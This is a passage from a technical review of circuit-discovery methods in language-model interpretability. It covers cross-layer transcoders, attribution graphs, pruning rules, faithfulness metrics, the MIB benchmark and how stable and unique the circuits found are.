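In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), Anthropic's interpretability team developed the method further by training **cross-layer transcoders**. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The team used up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

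The main benefit of cross-layer transcoders is shorter paths. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, each strengthening the next. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. But in the same example, features for Copenhagen and Denmark also reinforced each other from layer to layer, and the shorter graph does not show this. If the original model works that way, the simpler circuit misrepresents the mechanism.

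When every MLP layer was replaced, the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original only 50% of the time. Barez and colleagues cite this figure as a limitation, and it is a serious one, though the test left out tokens that the original model predicted with at least 80% confidence. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's errors back in as constants and freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors, which makes the model match the original exactly on that prompt.

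They then draw an **attribution graph**. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens, the errors and the most likely outputs, and its edges are contributions calculated essentially as in Dunefsky et al. The error nodes have no inputs, so nobody can trace them further back. For a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and the graph could not explain why the model refused.

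Even a short prompt can give millions of edges. To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and rescale those entering each node so that they add up to 1. With A as the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence of each node on each other node is

influence = A + A² + A³ + …

The first term covers direct edges, the second covers paths of two edges, and so on. If a feature directly supplies 20% of the answer's input and 30% of the input to a second feature, which supplies 50% of the answer's input, the first feature's influence is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35. By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence on the answer, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

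Compared with the greedy search, this rule gives credit to a node that acts through many weak paths, and it can keep nodes that suppress the answer. The choice of cut-off still matters a great deal, as one prompt that ends in an acronym shows:

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score here measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes. It does not involve ablating the circuit.

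### Checking the graphs by intervention

Pruning by attribution does not test anything, so Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by changing features in the original model. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contained one path that worked out the last digit from 6 and 9, and others that estimated the size of the sum. When they reversed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, which fits the idea of separate paths. Adding 9 to itself would also give a last digit of 8, but that pattern did not hold when they reversed the features for the 9. The model then answered 91, whereas adding 6 to itself would give a last digit of 2.

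Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. This is encouraging, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that when attention is frozen, an experiment is almost bound to confirm the direct edges, because they are linear effects of fixed weights. Only the indirect effects really test the graph. When they compared larger sets of changes in the original and replacement models, the two models agreed fairly well one layer later, but the agreement worsened in the layers after that.

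Frozen attention is also the most serious gap in what the graphs can explain. When "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared before, but not how an induction head found the right word. A graph of the IOI circuit would have the same gap, since the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend.

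Ameisen and colleagues also found a problem with connections computed from the weights alone, which had been Dunefsky and colleagues' main reason for using transcoders. Because millions of features share one residual stream, two features can have a large inner product even if they are never active together. Many of the largest connections to a feature for naming games came from unrelated or uninterpretable features. Weighting each connection by how often the two features were active together removed many of these, but the result then depends on the choice of texts. The connections were much easier to interpret when limited to features active on addition problems. The greater-than result had a similar advantage because it started with features that respond to that task.

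### Pruning made for cross-layer transcoders

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library that generates attribution graphs for open-weight models. Others have since worked on pruning, partly because asking a language model to describe every feature is expensive. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, choose the features for a task first and describe only those. They score each feature by applying EAP's estimate to it and summing over all the places the feature writes to.

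On each prompt, they keep the K features with the largest absolute scores and run the model with only those features. On IOI, circuits with K = 50 had a faithfulness of 0.27 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.29 in Gemma-2-2B. At K = 200, faithfulness rose to 0.43 and 0.55. The circuits are small enough to study, but they leave about half or more of the behaviour unexplained, and some of that loss may come from the transcoders rather than the pruning.

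Chen and colleagues also tried patching features one at a time, in the style of ACDC. This worked well at K = 50, but adding more features hardly helped. On average, only about 255 features in Llama and 185 in Gemma had any effect when patched alone, apparently because other features made up for the change, so patching could not rank the rest. For features this fine-grained, the gradient estimate is therefore more useful for pruning than the patching it approximates.

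A second version of the method patches features near the cut-off together with features already in the circuit, to catch those that matter mainly in combination. It raises a feature's score if the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. In Llama, this kept a feature for words beginning with J that would otherwise have been cut, and which strengthened a later feature for given names. At K = 50, the second version brought the output about as close to the full model's as the first did at K = 75. At K = 200, the two versions were practically the same.

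Chen and colleagues report that about 4,000 randomly chosen active features were needed to match 100 chosen by their score. Random selection is an easy baseline to beat, as it was with Yao and colleagues' random circuits. The new score also beat a harder baseline, choosing the 100 most active features, with a KL divergence of 1.13 against 1.52 in Llama.

### Circuits of ordinary neurons

The formula for connecting two transcoder features also works for neurons in a layer like GPT-2's. Each neuron has input and output weights, so its contribution to a later neuron is its activation times an inner product of fixed weights, with no reconstruction error. A transcoder can offer fewer and clearer units, which earlier evidence suggested was a large advantage. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), about 100 SAE features explained most of Pythia-70M's behaviour on subject-verb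 agreement, whereas it took roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

Arora and colleagues found that much of this gap arose because earlier studies had generally used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which mix the contributions of all its neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better attribution method, RelP, closed the rest of the gap. It freezes the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity, then calculates gradients through the resulting linear model. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for the version of integrated gradients they tested.

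With these changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The evidence for this task is strong because Arora and colleagues tested the circuits by ablation in the original model and on held-out prompts. The connections were less sparse. When they pruned edges, a circuit that exceeded 80% faithfulness still had about 100,000 edges.

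They also repeated one of Anthropic's case studies, on the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Tracing gave 257 neurons. They picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. The six groups match those that Anthropic's researchers had found with cross-layer transcoders in a different model, so the transcoders were not needed to find them.

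*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) raises a further doubt about what transcoders add. It measures how well each of six transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters reproduces the way an MLP layer's output responds to small changes in its input. In the late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a sparse set of the layer's own neurons. Features that closely resembled single neurons accounted for nearly all of the transcoders' score.

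Using neurons also avoids the need to train a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. They found that transcoder features were more interpretable than neurons and gave better graphs, but Arora and colleagues object that the comparison included only neurons above an activation threshold. Running the same tracing method on all the neurons would be fairer. Circuit size remains a problem for both approaches, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

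## Testing whether a circuit behaves like the full model

Most of the searches described so far look for a circuit that scores well on one metric, one set of prompts and one kind of ablation. A good score under those conditions is therefore expected, and doesn't show whether the circuit behaves like the full model in other respects. To test that, a researcher should run the circuit on held-out prompts, compare it with random circuits, ablate the circuit itself, look at results on individual prompts, and then check whether the circuit reproduces the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. The early checks are easy to run and rule out the worst circuits, and the later ones can find faults that the others miss. The results of every check depend on the kind of ablation, so the researcher has to choose it first.

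### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind every faithfulness score:

- how finely the graph divides the model
- whether one ablates nodes, edges or whole paths
- what replaces the ablated activations
- which token positions the ablation covers
- whether it destroys the clean signal or restores it
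- whether it changes the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

They then retested the IOI circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported 87% after replacing whole heads with averages at specific token positions. Using activations from single prompts instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every position. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised it. Ablating edges at specific positions, which is closest to what Wang and colleagues claim about the circuit, gave a median well over 100%. Some other combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one.

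The order of averaging and dividing also affects the result. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and calculating a percentage for each prompt first gave substantially higher results for their circuit.

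Miller and colleagues also explain why, in the ACDC study, the method recovered circuits compiled by Tracr only when it set removed edges to zero. In one of these transformers, an edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so swapping activations between them preserves this information and the edge seems unnecessary. Setting the edge to zero destroys the information, which makes the edge seem essential. Conmy and colleagues had treated the circuit needed under zero ablation as the correct answer. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit needed under swapping, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly.

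The choice of ablation is part of how the task is defined. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who only wants to know how the model chooses which name. If one circuit scores 0.8 under one kind of ablation and another scores 0.9 under a different kind, the scores can't show which circuit is better.

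Scores can also be far from 1 without any error in the procedure. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a feature circuit in Pythia-70M with a faithfulness of 3.48 and one in a Gemma model with 0.07. Including more features moved the scores towards 1, but slowly and unevenly.

### Held-out prompts and random circuits

Testing the circuit on held-out prompts shows whether the search fitted it to quirks of the prompts it used. The full model has to be tested on the same held-out prompts, because it may fail on them too, as in Yao and colleagues' test on capital cities. It also helps if the held-out prompts differ from the search prompts in more than the random draw, for example by using new names and objects.

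Random circuits provide a lower bound for comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned this comparison into a statistical test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They built 100 random circuits of a given size by adding random paths from input to output, then checked whether a published circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of them. They tested the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, induction and Python documentation circuits in smaller transformers, and two Tracr circuits.

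The induction and Python circuits beat random circuits that contained 30% of the model's edges, and the IOI and greater-than circuits beat random circuits that contained 90%. These results are less impressive than they sound, because a random circuit generally works only if it contains all the important edges. If a task needs 50 edges and a random circuit includes each edge with 90% probability, it will contain all 50 only 0.5% of the time.

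### Removing the circuit

If a model relies on a circuit to perform a task, it should fail at the task when the circuit is ablated. Shi and colleagues compared the damage from ablating each circuit with that from ablating random circuits of the same size. For all four circuits found in trained models, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating random sets of edges from outside it. When the random sets could include edges from anywhere in the model, this was still true of every circuit except the Python one.

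However, the amount of damage was an unreliable guide. Ablating the IOI or greater-than circuit with activations from corrupted prompts changed the model's score more than ablating the entire model did, possibly because a fully corrupted model gives a coherent answer to a different prompt, whereas a partly corrupted one combines signals from two prompts. Ablating with zeros did not have this effect.

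Shi and colleagues also applied three stricter tests:

- **Equivalence.** If the circuit is as good as the model, each should score higher on about half of the prompts. They allowed a margin of 10 percentage points either way.
- **Independence.** If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the model's score on a prompt should reveal nothing about the score of what remains after ablating the circuit.
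- **Minimality.** They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of its edges and measured the change. Repeating this shows how much the score changes when an irrelevant edge disappears. They call an edge of the circuit unnecessary if removing it does not clearly matter more than 90% of these removals.

| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the model | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
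| Two Tracr circuits | same scores as the model | passes | passes |
| Induction | 3% | passes | passes |
| Python documentation | 10% | fails | unclear |
| IOI | 24% | fails | fails |
| Greater-than | 7% | fails | fails |

The main text describes the Python circuit as minimal, but the appendix contradicts this, reporting that fewer than half of the circuit's edges make a significant difference. About half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit could be removed without much loss of faithfulness.

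None of the four circuits from trained models passed the equivalence test, but that test measures how often the circuit scores lower than the model, not by how much. A circuit that did very slightly worse on every prompt would therefore fail. The independence test, by contrast, can be too easy to pass. A circuit passes if the test detects no relationship, which is more likely with few prompts, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test misses a real one. The induction circuit passed on only 40 sequences, so its pass is weaker evidence than the failures of the other three.

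### Individual prompts

Large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The score is a ratio, so it can become that large when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, but the wide middle range is harder to dismiss as an artifact.

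uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which a circuit does worst. They measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's for a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. The table shows the results for pairs that matched in the same way as in the original studies. In IOI, for instance, both prompts mention the same place and object.

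| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Even in its ten worst cases, the greater-than circuit's top answer was a permissible year, but the IOI circuit sometimes fails completely on ordinary sentences. In one of them, Stephen and Jacob have had fun at a house, and the text ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The full model predicts "Stephen", while the circuit predicts "Jacob", with a logit more than 6 points above that of any other word.

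In their main experiment, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired every clean prompt with every corrupted one, so the place and object could differ too. The IOI circuit's average divergence rose to 5.15 and its maximum to 14.64. They defend this harder test because Wang and colleagues' explanation doesn't depend on the place or the object. The test is fair to the explanation, but matched pairs are a fairer way to test the circuit, since the search that found it used only such pairs.

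The failures seem to have a pattern. Among the ten worst matched pairs, seven involve a kiss or a necklace and one involves a ring, although the prompts use eight different objects. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. All ten sentences also share one template, so the wording may matter as much as the object.

By one calculation, about 1,050 independent prompts are enough for this check to put an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. The bound is the sample's 99.5th percentile, and it does not cover the worst case, which no sample can bound.

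### Wrong answers

A circuit should also reproduce the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) divided prompts by whether the full model answered correctly, then measured how often a circuit chose the same answer as the model in each group. On IOI, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time while reproducing none of its errors.

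Several published methods produce circuits that come close to this. The results below are for ablation with averages:

| IOI circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' manual circuit | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
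| Edge Pruning | about 264 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

EAP-IG reproduces the most errors, but that may be because its circuit is large, with a fifth of the model's edges. The three automated searches all tried to match the model's whole output distribution, including its mistakes, but the mistakes were evidently too rare to have much influence on the result. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in ACDC's search, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

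Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. Gemma-2-2B was wrong on 38% of the prompts in ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. A circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

Another possibility is that the model is often nearly undecided when it makes a mistake, so a small discrepancy changes the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing right and wrong answers with similar margins between the top two candidates. This removed the gap for Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions. Agreement on right answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for wrong ones. On IOI, every circuit still did worse on errors.

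They then searched for what the manual IOI circuit was missing and added 63 combinations of an attention head and a token position. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on errors and fell by only 0.4 percentage points on correct answers. Random additions of the same structure gave between 17% and 41% agreement on errors. Biasing the circuit towards the wrong name gave 20%, so the extended circuit must contain information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

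Much of that information concerns the object in the sentence. In 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, the circuit switched to the correct name when the added heads received the word "snack" in place of the original object. The effect ran largely through the S-inhibition heads, which were already in the circuit but had not been receiving this input. This fits the failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found with kisses and necklaces. Both results suggest that the model's choice of name depends partly on what the gift is, and the standard account of the IOI circuit leaves this out.

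Testing whether a circuit makes the same errors as the model rules out circuits that only solve the task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that passing this test does not prove that the circuit uses the same mechanism as the model.

### Weight-sparse models

The clearest examples of circuits that solve a task in their own way come from models trained to have simple circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so each node connects to few others. Pruning these models gave circuits about 16 times smaller than pruning ordinary models with a similar loss on their training text. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* measures interpretability by the size of the pruned circuit.

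Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with small models trained on simple stories. The circuits were again usually smaller than in ordinary models, and they looked understandable. But they often differed from what the full model was doing:

- **A nonsense task.** Drori pruned a model to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which the model had never learned to do. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.
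- **Missing attention.** In the full model, one head looks back at the name in order to choose the pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every word. It still works because the only remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.
- **Changed roles.** One node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit. Another detected questions only after pruning.
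- **Failure on new prompts.** In a simplified IOI task, the model had to refer back to the first of two people as "him" or "her". All the prompts used for pruning had one man and one woman, so choosing the opposite of the second person's gender worked equally well. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. Of the 77 pruning runs that reached a low loss, many gave almost no probability to the right answer on those prompts.

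This can happen because the pruning objective rewards right answers and small size, regardless of what each node does in the full model. Suppose one node adds 3 to the logit of "she" after female names and another subtracts 3, so that they cancel out in the full model. If pruning removes the second node, the first becomes a working pronoun circuit, although the model never used it that way. With thousands of nodes, a search can find many such combinations, and the smallest circuit may well be one of them.

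Layer normalisation gives pruned circuits another shortcut. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up whatever is left, so a few nodes with a weak effect can determine the answer. When Drori fixed the scaling factors at their original values, the circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another.

The original paper partly answers this question. Gao and colleagues ablated only the nodes of their circuits and left the rest of the model running, which severely damaged performance, so the nodes are necessary in the full model. However, a node can be necessary in one role and play another after pruning, so this result does not answer Drori's main objection. On the other hand, Drori replaced pruned nodes with zeros because that gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori suspects that averages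 would have given more faithful circuits but added about 100 nodes to the circuit for choosing a pronoun.

Drori's results are evidence against the pruning method but reveal little about weight-sparse training itself. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) avoids the problem by trying to explain single weights. It examines a model from Gao and colleagues, Drori's models and an ordinary Pythia-70M. It concludes that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in the ordinary models.

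### The MIB benchmark

Pruning methods are hard to compare across papers because each study chooses its own prompts, ablation and circuit size. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixes these choices in a public benchmark. Its circuit track covers four tasks: IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and easy and hard ARC science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Every prompt has a fixed corrupted version. Researchers submit circuits, and a server tests them on private prompts. The private IOI prompts contain new names and objects.

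To avoid favouring one circuit size, the benchmark measures faithfulness f at sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and calculates two areas, where k is the share of edges kept:

CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) = ∫ f(k) dk, from k = 0 to 1
CMD (integrated circuit–model distance) = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, from k = 0 to 1

A high CPR means the method finds components that help with the task, and a CMD near 0 means its circuits behave like the full model. Suppose one method has a faithfulness of 1.4 at half of the circuit sizes and 1 at the rest, while another has 0.6 at half of the sizes and 1 at the rest. Both have a CMD of 0.2, but the first has a CPR of 1.2 and the second has a CPR of 0.8.

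Both areas give large circuits most of the weight. A method whose circuits recovered nothing below 1% of the edges and everything at 1% or above would have a CMD of less than 0.01, compared with about 0.75 for random circuits. Yet the circuits below 1% are the ones a person has some chance of understanding.

In the original comparison, EAP-IG did best on average on both scores. A method that learns masks, plain EAP, and a variant of EAP-IG that averages gradients over activations instead of inputs were all competitive. Patching every edge individually did well on IOI in GPT-2 small (a CMD of 0.02) but badly in Qwen (0.49). Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because the method was so slow that they used fewer prompts, and because it measures each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

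They also trained a model to solve IOI using a known circuit. On this model, the version of EAP-IG that did best overall scored 0.71 at telling edges in the circuit from edges outside it, where 0.5 is chance. Plain EAP with averages scored 0.78. So a method can do well at matching a model's behaviour but less well at finding its actual circuit, though this result comes from a single model.

A competition at the BlackboxNLP workshop extended the comparison. According to Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, three teams entered eight circuit methods. One team averaged the scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG, and its "hybrid" entry added Edge Pruning that started from EAP-IG's scores. Another repeatedly resampled the training prompts and discarded edges whose effect changed sign, then balanced helpful edges against those with large effects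 in either direction. The third scored whole paths instead of edges. The table shows CMD on the private prompts, where lower is better:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen | Colours, Qwen | Colours, Llama | Easy science, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
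| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – | – |
| Stable edges | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.03 |

The new methods improved on the old ones by only 0.01 in most of these columns, and the stable-edge method did much worse on one. Path scoring reached 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen. The gains were larger on CPR, where the hybrid ensemble reached 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. This higher score is better only for finding components that help, because circuits with an average faithfulness of 2.43 behave quite unlike the model. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is a clear winner, and they did not compare running times.

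The leaderboard stayed open to new entries after the competition. Its two scores use the average logit difference over all prompts, so they can't show whether a circuit reproduces the model's answers to individual prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that circuits failed to reproduce many of Gemma's errors on ARC questions from this benchmark.

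## Testing whether the circuit is the only one

Many different circuits can match the full model closely. A researcher can check whether repeating the procedure returns the same circuit, and also whether a different circuit would pass the same tests. A procedure can keep returning one circuit even when others would pass. In the min(1, a + b) example, ACDC finds the same single edge every time, but only because it always tests the edges in the same order.

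### Repeating the search

In their variance analysis of EAP-IG, Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. In one test, they drew 100 sets of prompts at random from the original set, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. In a second test, they generated new prompts of the same kind, and in a third, they paraphrased the existing ones. Circuit error in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

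| What changed | Average Jaccard similarity | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the original set | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Resampling changed the circuits most, which is odd because two resampled sets should differ about as much as two fresh sets of the same size. The rows also don't cover the same tasks, because the team did not paraphrase the prompts for the subject-verb task, on which the instruction-tuned model's circuits had errors of around 0.75. The table is therefore good evidence that circuits change when the prompts do, but weak evidence about which kind of prompt change matters most.

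The circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 small, the similarities sometimes clustered around several values, which suggests that the search switched between a few circuits.

The circuit also depended on the method's settings. For greater-than in the instruction-tuned model, EAP-IG returned 28 edges when it summed the scores and replaced activations with averages, and 10 when it took the median score and used corrupted activations. The reported similarity of 0.086 means that the two circuits shared only three edges, yet their errors were almost the same, at 0.19 and 0.20.

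The IOI results from the same model are less informative. Seven settings gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges, and all of them disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Circuits that fail this often can't show that good circuits are unstable. Changing a single edge also lowers similarity a lot in circuits this small. Replacing one edge in a circuit of six lowers it from 1 to 5/7, or 0.71.

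### Every explanation of a tiny network

Testing every possible circuit is feasible only in a very small network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran its subgraphs one by one, with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

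Next, they interpreted each circuit by assigning a logic gate to every neuron in a way that fitted its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two ways to compute XOR:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

For each algorithm, they looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. They tested each candidate by changing a step in the algorithm, making the matching change in the network, and comparing the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different assignments of steps to neurons.

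The count of 85 probably overstates the number of distinct circuits. Méloux and colleagues did not require a circuit to be minimal, so a working circuit plus a useless edge counts as another circuit. But the result for the two algorithms doesn't depend on how circuits are counted. The two algorithms have different intermediate steps, and a perfect score on this test could not show which one the network was using.

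When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several gates at once, up to four, reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. The implications for language models are unclear, because they are far larger but must also perform far more tasks. The team also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

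### Different edges, same function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines this question in language models. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave Pythia models a copying task in which the model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five again, and must then produce the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. The team ran ACDC three times, with fresh prompts, for each of these five conditions in each of five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits.

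The circuits seemed to specialise in common or rare words when compared by their edges. In every model, two circuits from the same band were slightly more alike on average than two from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. In Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. The results also varied a great deal between repeated runs. Only 21% to 27% of the edges in that model appeared in all three runs on the same band.

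To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that all five conditions shared and added those found in only one band. The added edges improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. Edges that handled rare words, for example, would have helped mainly on rare words.

The edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in the four models above 70 million parameters. The edges found in all five recovered only 67% of circuit accuracy in Pythia-160M and 14% in Pythia-1.4B. The larger model apparently has more possible routes, so fewer edges appear in every run.

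The team also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, the output followed the swapped-in target at least 94% of the time, about as often as with swaps within a band. This shows that the bands represent the answer in the same format, but it is weaker evidence of how the model finds the answer, because the most effective swaps were in late layers.

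These circuits are not quite interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, but circuits for the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to size, since the circuits for rare words were larger. In a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, the circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. The replication did reproduce the main result, that the edges found in most conditions recover nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

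### All of a node's edges, or only the selected ones

The way researchers usually run a circuit makes these differences easy to miss. Suppose ACDC selects the edge from head 3.2 to MLP 5 and no other edge from that head. In **source-level** evaluation, every later component still receives the head's clean output. In **edge-level** evaluation, only MLP 5 receives it, and the rest receive the corrupted version. Source-level evaluation therefore tests whether the circuit contains the right components, while edge-level evaluation also tests the selected connections.

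Bayat Makou and colleagues compared source-level and edge-level evaluation on the core of edges that all five conditions shared. The core's accuracy was 22 percentage points higher at source level in Pythia-70M and 85 points higher in Pythia-1.4B, where its edge-level accuracy was about 12%. Source-level evaluation can therefore make a set of edges look nearly complete when it performs poorly at edge level. The effect on a full circuit must be smaller, because ACDC's full circuits for Pythia-1.4B already scored 88% at edge level, which leaves at most 12 points to gain.

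Source-level scores are especially poor for comparing circuits, because two circuits whose edges start from the same nodes get identical scores, no matter how much their edges differ.

### A control with two real mechanisms

The finding that circuits for different bands do the same thing means little unless the tests can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token indicated which rule to apply. One rule was to find an earlier occurrence of a word in the prompt and copy the word that followed it. The other was to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

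Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating a group of attention heads damaged only the copying, and ablating the MLPs in the same layers damaged only the recall from the table. The researchers therefore knew before searching for circuits that the two rules depended on different components in these six models.

They then used the same procedure on these six models. Circuits from repeated runs on one rule had a Jaccard similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. The procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are as distinct as these.

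Two mechanisms in a pretrained model may be much less distinct, and Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that the control does not cover such cases. They also list other limits:

- **Small effects.** Depending on the model, the transfer test reliably detects only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. Edges from one band did help that band slightly more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. This difference disappeared when the team replaced activations with zeros, but that also reduced accuracy to almost nothing in the larger models, so there was little left to compare.
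- **Positions.** The circuits don't distinguish between positions in the text. Two bands could use the same edge at different positions, and the test would treat this as the same computation.
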